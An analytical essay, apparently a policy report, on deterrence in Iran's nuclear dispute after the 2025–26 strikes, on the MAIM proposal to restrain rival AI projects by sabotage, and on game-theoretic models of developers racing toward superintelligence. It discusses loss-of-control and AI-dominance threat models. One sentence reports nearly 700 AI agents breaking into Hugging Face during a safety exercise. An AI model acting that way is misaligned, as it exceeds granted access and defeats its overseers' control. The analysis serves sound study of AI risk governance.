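On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was breaking its inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, days before Iranian and American negotiators were due to meet. On 22 June the United States bombed nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and President Donald Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The fighting ended on 24 June.

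Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Inspectors have not been able to check the stockpile since the attacks. The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, published in Persian as Tabnak's *Text of Rafael Grossi's Report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026), describes what followed. On 2 July 2025, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September, Iran agreed with Grossi in Cairo on new inspection procedures. European governments then brought back United Nations sanctions, and in November Iran declared that agreement over.

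In early 2026 the United States gathered ships and aircraft near Iran and demanded that it stop enriching uranium altogether. Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, said the president was curious why Iran had not "capitulated". Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, answered, "Because we are Iranian." Iran was bargaining in private, though his answer sounds like that of a government moved by national pride. Reuters' *Trump curiosity, Araqchi defiance shape Thursday's US-Iran nuclear talks narrative* reports that Iran was considering sending half of its highly enriched uranium abroad and diluting the rest, in return for an end to sanctions and recognition of its right to enrich.

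Iran also warned that it would treat American bases across the region as targets and attack Israel, according to KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026). The Omani mediator announced significant progress after talks in Geneva on 26 February, but the United States and Israel attacked Iran two days later.

American threats did not make Iran renounce enrichment, and Iranian threats did not deter the United States and Israel from attacking, much as Fuhrmann and Kreps would have expected. Iran did retaliate in a costly way, closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Fighting died down in April, and in June the American and Iranian governments signed a memorandum. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) says the memorandum ended the war, although The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear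 work with US war deadlocked* still treated the war as unresolved in November. Neither the war nor the memorandum settled the nuclear dispute.

Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the power station at Bushehr in September 2026 but no other nuclear site. The same month, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. In his November report, Grossi said he could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. He noted regular traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran is thought to store its highly enriched uranium. The same complex contains an enrichment facility that inspectors have never seen and were due to visit on the day Israel attacked in 2025.

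None of this proves that Iran is building a weapon, and Iran denies that it wants one. But the attacks made it harder to find out whether it is. Iran now argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. Iran could be using this argument to hide something, but it also has reason to fear that inspectors' findings will help its enemies choose targets.

In late 2026, the United States gave Iran mixed signals about punishment and reward. On 4 November, Trump said he would bomb Iran again because "long term, it's the only answer." His vice-president, JD Vance, blamed the war for their party's losses in the congressional elections, which may have made another attack seem less likely. On 9 November, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) described Trump as more hopeful about diplomacy than before. Three days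 later, Trump said he didn't need a deal. Iran's leaders could reasonably doubt both that defiance would bring another attack and that a concession would prevent one. The head of Iran's security council repeated that the country would not send its uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

### Which programmes stopped?

| Programme | What the government could lose by continuing or gain by stopping | Result |
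|---|---|---|
| South Korea and Taiwan | American protection and trade | Stopped before building a bomb |
| South Africa | Better foreign relations before a change of government | Destroyed six bombs |
| Libya | An end to sanctions and better relations with the West | Gave up its equipment in 2003 |
| Iraq after Osirak | Little, since Israel had already attacked | Continued in secret until 1991 |
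| North Korea | Fuel and reactors, from 1994 to 2002 | Froze plutonium production, then built a bomb |
| Iran | Relief from sanctions, from 2015 to 2018 | Accepted limits, then abandoned them; unknown since June 2025 |

The governments that stopped seeking a weapon usually depended on the country pressing them to stop, or expected to be better off afterwards. In South Africa and Argentina, domestic change mattered at least as much as foreign pressure. Iraq, North Korea and Iran had less to lose from further sanctions, and had good reason to think their enemies would still want to overthrow them if they gave in.

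The strangeness of a government's aims seems to matter less. Libya's Gaddafi was as eccentric as any ruler in the table, yet he gave up his programme, while South Korea's cautious generals had secretly started one. Timing probably matters more, since South Korea and Taiwan were still years from a weapon when the United States intervened, as was Libya, even after decades of trying.

With so few cases, we cannot separate the effect of dependence from that of protection or timing. Iran is the most useful case because the same government has both accepted and rejected limits. It stopped its organised weapons work in 2003, when American troops had just overthrown Iraq's government, so fear probably helped. It accepted inspected limits in 2015, when sanctions were hurting and there was a way to end them. It has been least cooperative since 2025, after its enemies attacked it twice during talks.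 Another threat would therefore probably do less to change its mind than evidence that the attacks would stop if it complied.

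## What does deterrence in AI competition assume about rival governments?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that governments use the prospect of attack to restrain one another's AI projects. Three months later, in June 2025, Israel and the United States carried out a similar kind of attack when they bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI systems. They named their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

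### What the proposal says

Superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a government with sole control of it could invent weapons nobody else could match, and might even find every hidden nuclear submarine and missile launcher. Its rivals would then survive only if it let them. If the government lost control of the AI, its rivals would also be in danger. They therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expect the government to keep control or lose it.

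They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and a lead of a few months could become impossible to close.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI projects are already so easy to sabotage that any government trying to dominate the others should expect rivals to stop its project before it is finished. They describe increasingly severe actions a rival might take. The last column of the table shows whether each action is denial or retaliation.

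| Step | What the rival does | Kind of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what the project is doing | None yet, but it makes the later steps possible |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly damages the work | Denial |
| Open cyberattack | Disrupts data centres or their power supply | Denial, plus the loss of other services |
| Physical attack | Destroys data centres or power plants | Denial, with much greater losses |
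| Broader hostilities | Attacks or threatens things unrelated to AI | Retaliation |

Most of their other suggestions are meant to stop a dispute from escalating by accident. Governments should tell one another what would provoke each step of escalation, and build large data centres far from cities. They should prepare cyberattacks so they don't have to use missiles. Inspectors could distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services. These inspectors might be AI systems that report only whether a site is complying. Governments should also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will give governments time and a motive to develop better ways of checking on one another, and do not expect it to last for decades.

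### Whom the proposal leaves out

Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM "requires that destabilizing AI capabilities be restricted to rational actors." They have a separate plan for terrorists and what they call small pariah states. Governments would track advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling, and would protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) from theft. AI companies would make their systems refuse dangerous requests. These measures are all forms of denial, so they would obstruct an apocalyptic sect as well as they would obstruct a gang of kidnappers.

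But MAIM may fail to restrain even a rational government. A government can choose consistently and still want to be first more than it fears any threatened loss. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect that some officials might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. They compare this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and contrast it with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The threat of losing a data centre may not deter an official who is willing to risk human extinction to stay ahead.

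A government's reputation is also a poor guide to whether threats will deter it, as Gaddafi's decision to give up his nuclear programme showed. MAIM could deter a strange government that has other things to lose but fail to deter a respectable one that thinks it must win the AI race.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) assumes only that the target of a threat responds to costs and benefits, not that it is fully rational. It adds that the threatened loss must outweigh what the target hopes to gain. With superintelligence, the target may hope to gain permanent security and fear subjugation if it loses the race.

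### Why denial still depends on the target's aims

Destroying a data centre denies its use to any government, whatever that government's aims. But whether the threat of sabotage will deter a government from pursuing an AI project depends on how much it wants the project to succeed.

Suppose a project costs 50 and has a 40 per cent chance of success if nobody interferes. The table shows what two governments would expect to gain from trying, after paying for the project.

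| | Values success at 200 | Values success at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 80 − 50 = 30 | 400 − 50 = 350 |
| Sabotage stops half of such projects | 40 − 50 = −10 | 200 − 50 = 150 |
| Sabotage stops nine in ten | 8 − 50 = −42 | 40 − 50 = −10 |

A rival that can stop half of these projects will deter the first government, but it would have to stop more than seven in eight to deter the second.

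Deterrence is harder if the government has already spent most of the money. If it has only 5 left to pay, the rival would have to stop nearly 99 per cent of such projects to deter the government that values success at 1,000. In a 2025 commentary on MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, similarly objected that a government that halts its project loses much the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to succeed.

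*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to this and other criticisms. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even if a rival pursued superintelligence at all costs, increasingly severe sabotage would slow it down and force it to spend money on protection. They add that if it kept going, everybody would know that it was determined. They also doubt that any government would keep going if it expected such sabotage.

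The first part of this reply is reasonable, but slowing a project down is obstruction rather than deterrence. The doubt that anyone would persist is harder to accept because it assumes that no government wants the prize as badly as the second one in the table does. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right about existing governments, but the argument for MAIM starts from the premise that the prize is total dominance.

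If denial isn't enough, a government can threaten something else that the target values. The government that expects to gain 150 despite sabotage would be deterred only if it expected to lose more than 150 elsewhere. MIRI thinks that MAIM would probably have to rely on such threats, and that they are more likely to lead to war. They may also fail against leaders who believe that losing the race would destroy their government anyway, as Castro expected an invasion to destroy his. The threatening government would also have to act before the project succeeded. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, because a government beaten to human-level AI might have no second strike.

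Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM depends on preemption rather than retaliation, so they reject the objection that a victim might not know who sabotaged its project. This is fair for the lower steps of the escalation ladder, since sabotage disables a project whoever carries it out. But the original proposal also includes threats against things unrelated to AI, and the target can take those threats seriously only if it knows who is making them and why.

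Secrecy also makes deterrence harder. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI training is unpredictable, so developers may mistake some sabotage for an ordinary fault. Such sabotage may slow a project without risking war, but a government that blames its own engineers will not realize that its project has provoked a rival. To deter that government, the saboteur has to give up some secrecy, which increases the risk of war.

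### Hiding, trying again and hurrying

A government that expects sabotage can also make its project harder to stop. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a government could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move the work elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction.

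This cost would discourage many governments, but one that values success highly might pay it. It would also have to be patient, because building underground adds several years. An impatient government is more likely to leave its project exposed and try to finish before anyone stops it.

A determined government also has reason to try again after sabotage. MIRI expects sabotage mostly to cause delays, because developers could restore a copy of the system saved before the damage. It estimates that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. If sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, and every attempt it doesn't stop succeeds, a government that tries five times has about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

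MIRI thinks delay alone is too small a loss to deter a government that hopes to dominate the world. This is probably true of a patient government. The first government in the table values success at 200. If sabotage only delayed its project by two years, a yearly discount factor of 0.95 would reduce that value to about 180, and a 40 per cent chance of success would be worth about 72, which is still more than 50. With a discount factor of 0.5, success would be worth only 50 and a 40 per cent chance of it only 20, so the government would stay out.

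Delay also hurts a leading country more when a rival is close behind. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States when they wrote, so a year's delay could have ended the American lead. Sabotage may therefore be a stronger threat against a country with a narrow lead than MIRI suggests.

Hurrying is the most dangerous response to such a threat. Suppose a rival has a 10 per cent chance each month of finding and stopping a project. A twelve-month project has a 28 per cent chance of surviving, and a six-month project has a 53 per cent chance. If half of the twelve months were for safety testing, the government could nearly double its chance of finishing by skipping the tests. A threat meant partly to prevent loss of control could then make loss of control more likely.

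Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats the RAND commentary's point that a government that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack, so it would have a strong incentive to get there first. The government making the threat can weaken this incentive by acting early, while superintelligence is still years away and an impatient rival gives it little weight. MIRI recommends a much earlier limit for a different reason. A limit on making advanced chips, or on gathering large numbers of them in one place, would be easier to monitor than a limit on what AI systems may do. But it would also delay useful AI, a serious drawback that MAIM is meant to avoid.

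Deterrence also requires that a government benefit from restraint. MIRI's analyst reports that in war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams have commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret while both kept making progress. If a government expects sabotage whatever it does, it has no reason to slow down. MAIM depends on governments leaving one another's acceptable projects alone, but a government that has already broken into a rival's laboratories may find it hard to resist doing a little damage.

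### Where is the line?

A nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, but AI research becomes automated gradually. MIRI expects governments to advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack, as do Wildeford and Delaney. A system built to write software may also turn out to be good at AI research, and its developers often can't predict this. They can also improve a system considerably after its main training ends.

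Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a large number of AI systems designing their successors without human help would be a clear enough line. David Abecassis, another critic, worried that such a process could be over within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months or years, which would leave time to intervene. They also deny that a threat needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid, even though the exact threshold is unknown.

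The power grid is an easier case than AI research, however, because a country can stay far from that line without giving up anything it normally does. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most leading AI companies plan to automate their research. A threat against automated research would require these companies to abandon a plan they are already pursuing, so it is closer to compellence than to deterrence. A vague demand is then much harder to satisfy, since the companies would not know how much of the plan to give up.

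A government must also be able to see what its rival is doing. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a standoff based on sabotage would be stable only if each side could see enough of what the other was doing and could do enough damage. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they could see enough. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built for much less than its American competitors spent, and senior American officials said they were surprised.

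Arnold describes two ways that poor information could lead to disaster. A government might see a rival buying chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack a project that doesn't exist, or it might miss a real breakthrough. More intensive spying could reduce these errors, but the rival may not be able to tell whether the spies want to monitor its progress or steal its work.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect, and it needs inspections to detect them. The government could instead threaten something else until the rival let inspectors in. But this would be blackmail, since refusing inspections isn't yet a violation, and the rival would have good reason to resist.

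Mazarr and his colleagues feared that each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the fear of a rival's superintelligence would cause this danger with or without MAIM, and that agreed lines and inspections would reduce it. They are right that governments might attack even without MAIM, but a public commitment to attack on uncertain evidence would give each government a new reason to fear that the other was about to attack. Inspections might reduce the danger by more than this commitment increased it, but the commitment is easier to make and would probably come first.

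### Would anyone carry out the attack?

Even a government that saw a rival cross the line might decide not to attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If American leaders expected China to make that choice, they could ignore its threats.

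Mazarr also thinks that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think much less would be enough, because advanced AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide, its chips come from a fragile supply chain, and most laboratories have poor security. The two sides disagree partly about what an attacker would have to hit. Mazarr's objection is much stronger if developers can move the dangerous work to any of several hundred sites than if it can take place only at a few enormous ones.

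Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more willing to attack as they understand superintelligence better. They argue that trying to dominate everyone else could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. They also expect governments to start with mild steps, each making the next more believable. This could work, but the targeted government may conclude from the mild steps that its rival is afraid to go further.

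In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later estimated a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gave a 60 per cent chance that it would attack American projects severely enough to delay them by at least six months. If it did so, he gave a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 per cent chance that such threats or attacks will slow AI development by six months or more.

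These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that MAIM depends on China being frightened enough to risk a war and the United States being cautious enough to avoid one. Delaney thinks the American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. But he notes that American politicians might regard giving in as weak, and that the United States might doubt China's resolve because China did not act on earlier "final warnings".

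MAIM also assumes that both sides have an AI project worth protecting. A country far behind has little to lose if a rival disables its project. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing from the leaders. Such a government would resemble Japan's in 1941, and threatening its data centres would not stop it.

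Mazarr proposes the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while hiding, scattering and strengthening their own so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry to make conflict less likely. These measures would reduce the temptation to strike first, but would also make a reckless project harder to see or stop. Mazarr is less worried about that because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without giving any country a sudden, overwhelming advantage. If he is wrong, his proposal would remove a restraint that governments badly need.

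### What Washington and Beijing have said

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the American government called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the AI race (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). In September 2026 President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

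Chinese officials have put more emphasis on keeping advanced AI under human oversight, the Arabic news site Arab48 reported that month. But China is also competing. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

A government that wants to win is not necessarily willing to risk everything to do so. The American and Chinese governments have behaved as if they still have plenty to gain from each other. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed at their September 2026 summit in Washington to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of trade, and that the two countries had just extended a trade truce. We would not expect this if either government thought the other was about to gain the power to destroy it. The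 evidence is not conclusive, because a government might also keep relations calm while it tried to catch up.

At the same summit, the United States and China agreed to talk about AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called this the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China called it an AI dialogue. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean that the two governments are negotiating over the kind of AI that Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

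The talks did cover loss of control, at least in a limited sense. Before the summit, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that officials had discussed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) acting outside human control, and cyberattacks by groups other than governments. In a recent example of the first problem, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. A government can share this worry with a rival without believing that the rival's next model will destroy it.

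The White House did not say in September which agencies would run the channel or what kinds of incident they would report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to mention. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to concentrate on accidents that did serious harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

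On 10 November, Bessent still described most of this as yet to happen. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences. He expected Trump and Xi to take the dialogue further at their next meeting, scheduled for the following week in Shenzhen.

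A working channel would help even if the two governments did threaten each other's projects, because either could use it to explain that an attack by a runaway agent had been an accident. But the agreement doesn't limit AI development or provide for inspections, and its published terms don't cover what either side would do if the other came close to superintelligence. It therefore does almost nothing to ease the fear of a rival's dominance, on which most of the argument for MAIM rests.

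Neither government appears to have adopted the threats that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. In April 2025 MIRI asked why nobody could yet see threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither side seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as building the best model. Nothing in the September announcements or Bessent's November remarks suggests that this has changed.

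The absence of threats could mean that leaders don't believe superintelligence is close, or that they do but think an attack would be too dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that intelligence agencies and military hackers routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology. They probably do, and these preparations would matter in a war. But a secret plan can't deter a government that doesn't know about it, so for now American and Chinese developers have little reason to slow down for fear of sabotage.

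## Why might AI developers race despite danger and penalties?

AI developers have a reason to be careful even if no rival threatens to sabotage them, because a system that escaped human control could kill everyone, including its makers. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies went on building more capable systems. The signers may have thought the risk was small, or that others would take it anyway. David Tan, a finance researcher, argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even developers who took the danger entirely seriously could keep racing.

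### A catastrophe that cancels out

In the May 2026 draft of Tan's model, two developers compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. The first to deploy it pays a cost *I*. With probability *s* the system is safe and the developer wins a prize *V*, while the other gets nothing. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each of them *D*. A developer that expects its rival to deploy soon compares two outcomes:

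Deploying first: *sV* − (1 − *s*)*D* − *I*

Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − *s*)*D*

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it makes no difference to the choice. The developer deploys as soon as *sV* exceeds *I*.

If *I* is 10, *s* is 0.8 and *D* is 500, the developer will deploy once the prize exceeds 12.5. But a one-in-five chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 100, so deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 137.5. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". The table shows the outcomes for a prize of 100, which falls within it.

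| | *D* = 500 | *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | 80 − 100 − 10 = −30 | 80 − 200 − 10 = −130 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −100 | −200 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 70 | 70 |

Doubling the harm from the catastrophe doesn't change the advantage of going first, which stays at 70, or the threshold for deployment, which stays at 12.5. It only raises the top of the suicide region from 137.5 to 262.5, which widens the range of prizes for which both developers would race despite an expected loss.

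In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a government that does not strike can expect to keep its cities, so a larger loss from retaliation makes a strike less attractive. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, the argument applies to Washington and Beijing, and mutual destruction no longer deters either of them because each fears the other's victory more than a shared disaster.

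This result does not depend on how much the developers value the future. A developer with a discount factor of 0.99 would make the same choice as one with a discount factor of 0.5.

### Believing oneself the safer developer

The catastrophe cancels out exactly only if it is equally likely whichever developer deploys. A developer that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has another reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. This premium equals *D* multiplied by the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe.

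Suppose a developer gives its own system an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 78 per cent. With *D* at 500, the difference of two percentage points is worth 10, which equals the cost of deployment. The trigger falls from 12.5 to zero, so the developer would deploy a system that earned it nothing. If *D* were 1,000, it would even accept a further loss of 10 to go first. A developer that thinks its own system is safer therefore has more reason to hurry the more it fears a catastrophe. Both developers can believe that their own system is the safer one, although at least one must be wrong.

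Anthropic published similar reasoning in Claude's constitution, released in January 2026. The company describes its work as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Tan also assumes that powerful AI is coming regardless.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help. In Tan's model, a developer that thought its rival two percentage points safer would wait until the prize reached 25 instead of 12.5. But OpenAI would have to judge its rival safer than itself just when it had the most to gain from thinking otherwise.

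These documents are better evidence than anecdotes about what executives said in private, although companies also write them to attract staff, investors and public approval. They show that developers consider the argument respectable, but not whether a company would stop if the argument no longer favoured it.

### What if the rival might hold back?

If neither developer deploys, neither suffers the catastrophe. Tan's model omits this possibility because it starts when the race is already under way and each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. The next table includes it, with an assumed prize of 100, a loss of 500 from the catastrophe, and an even chance of each developer being first if both try to deploy.

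| | Rival holds back | Rival tries to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −100 |
| Try to deploy | −30 | −65 |

A developer does better by racing if it is sure its rival will race, and by waiting if it is sure its rival will wait. If it is unsure, it does better by waiting when it thinks the chance of the rival racing is below about 46 per cent. If the catastrophe's harm is set at 1,000, this threshold rises to 79 per cent. A larger catastrophe therefore makes developers more willing to wait, provided each thinks there is some chance that the other will wait.

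Waiting might also make the rival more careful. Tan assumes that systems become safer with longer research, but leaves out the possibility that one side's restraint gives the other more time. Suppose that if one developer held back, the other would feel less pressure and test its system until it had an 85 per cent chance of being safe. The first developer's trigger would then rise from 12.5 to about 44, or to 75 if the catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000. A small improvement in the rival's safety therefore has a large effect on the trigger, as a small belief in one's own superiority did.

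In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that governments competing for superintelligence face this kind of choice. Like proponents of MAIM, they assume that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others. They also assume that states care above all about their own survival. If both assumptions are true, they argue, racing is extremely dangerous. Rivals might attack the project. A system that could defeat a great power could also destroy the country that lost control of it. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government.

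They therefore treat the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Inspections would not have to be perfect to provide that much confidence.

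Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which the United States would still race, even though it believed it had a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. It would go ahead because it believed that if it held back, there would be a 20 per cent chance of China building one, which it considered as bad as losing control of its own. An agreement that cut that chance below 10 per cent would reverse the decision, even if the American government cared no more about humanity than before.

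The weakness of this argument is that the payoffs depend on who is deciding. A lone racer gets only 2 in the example because victory would probably bring war, loss of control or tyranny. A president or company founder who expected to be the tyrant might value victory at 12. He would then race even if he were certain that his rival would hold back, so inspections of the rival would not persuade him to stop.

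### How bad must a catastrophe be?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how much worse than defeat a catastrophe must be before a state would pause out of self-interest. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses makes its system completely safe but becomes less likely to win. They measure the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe victory. The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states.

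| Conditions | Pausing pays if the rival also pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little technological uncertainty | Above 1.6 | Above 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize | Above 0.8 | Above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | Above 0.8 | Above 2.2 |

In the first row, two states that rate the harm of a catastrophe at 5 would both pause if they trusted each other and both race if they did not. If they rated it at 10, each would pause whatever the other did.

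The result differs from Tan's because a state that pauses can still win. Under the conditions in the first row, it has about an 18 per cent chance of beating a rival that races, which reduces the overall chance of a catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 12 per cent. If the catastrophe is bad enough, that reduction is worth more to the state than the better chance of winning it would get by racing. In Tan's model, holding back cannot prevent a catastrophe, so it is never worthwhile, however bad the catastrophe would be.

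When one state is ahead, the two may choose differently. Suppose the leader would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both raced, and both states put the harm from a catastrophe at 3. The leader would pause, because it would probably win anyway. The other state would race, because racing would raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. By pausing, a responsible leader could therefore tempt a weaker rival to take risks. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion.

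They think governments' estimates of the danger are rising. Their evidence includes open letters by researchers, the international AI safety summit that Britain held in 2023, and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until somebody had shown it to be safe. This is weak evidence about what a president would do in a close race. In January 2025, for instance, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. Two of the paper's authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which organised several of the appeals.

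On this scale, defeat counts as 0 when the winner takes everything. A leader who thought defeat as bad as extinction would therefore score catastrophe as 0 too, and would race under any of the conditions in the table. Whether a leader considers extinction worse than defeat is thus a better test of whether fear of catastrophe can restrain him than whether he believes the danger is real.

### Hoping to live longer

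Some people hope that advanced AI will save their lives. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and that human lifespans might double. He did not say how much danger this would justify, but other writers have tried to calculate it.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence with risky surgery for a fatal condition. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing and everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would lengthen the average life unless the chance of it killing everyone exceeded 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years.

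This figure depends mostly on the hope of living for centuries. If success raised people's remaining years only from 40 to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent. For someone whose remaining years would rise from 10 to 30, it would be 67 per cent. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor should therefore prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

Discounting the future usually makes people more cautious about this gamble, because the danger is immediate and the extra centuries of life are far away. With the same death rates, the acceptable risk falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, and to about 7 per cent at a rate of 33 per cent. A very patient person is therefore usually harder to deter than an impatient one. The effect can reverse if people expect life after a successful launch to be much better as well as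 longer, because an impatient person wants to start enjoying it soon.

Most of Bostrom's calculations do not favour launching at once. Many favour waiting between a few months and several years while researchers make the system safer. In several cases the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly to test it, because researchers could learn most from the finished system. But he considers only people who are already alive, and leaves for another paper the loss of all the later generations that would never exist if humanity went extinct. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

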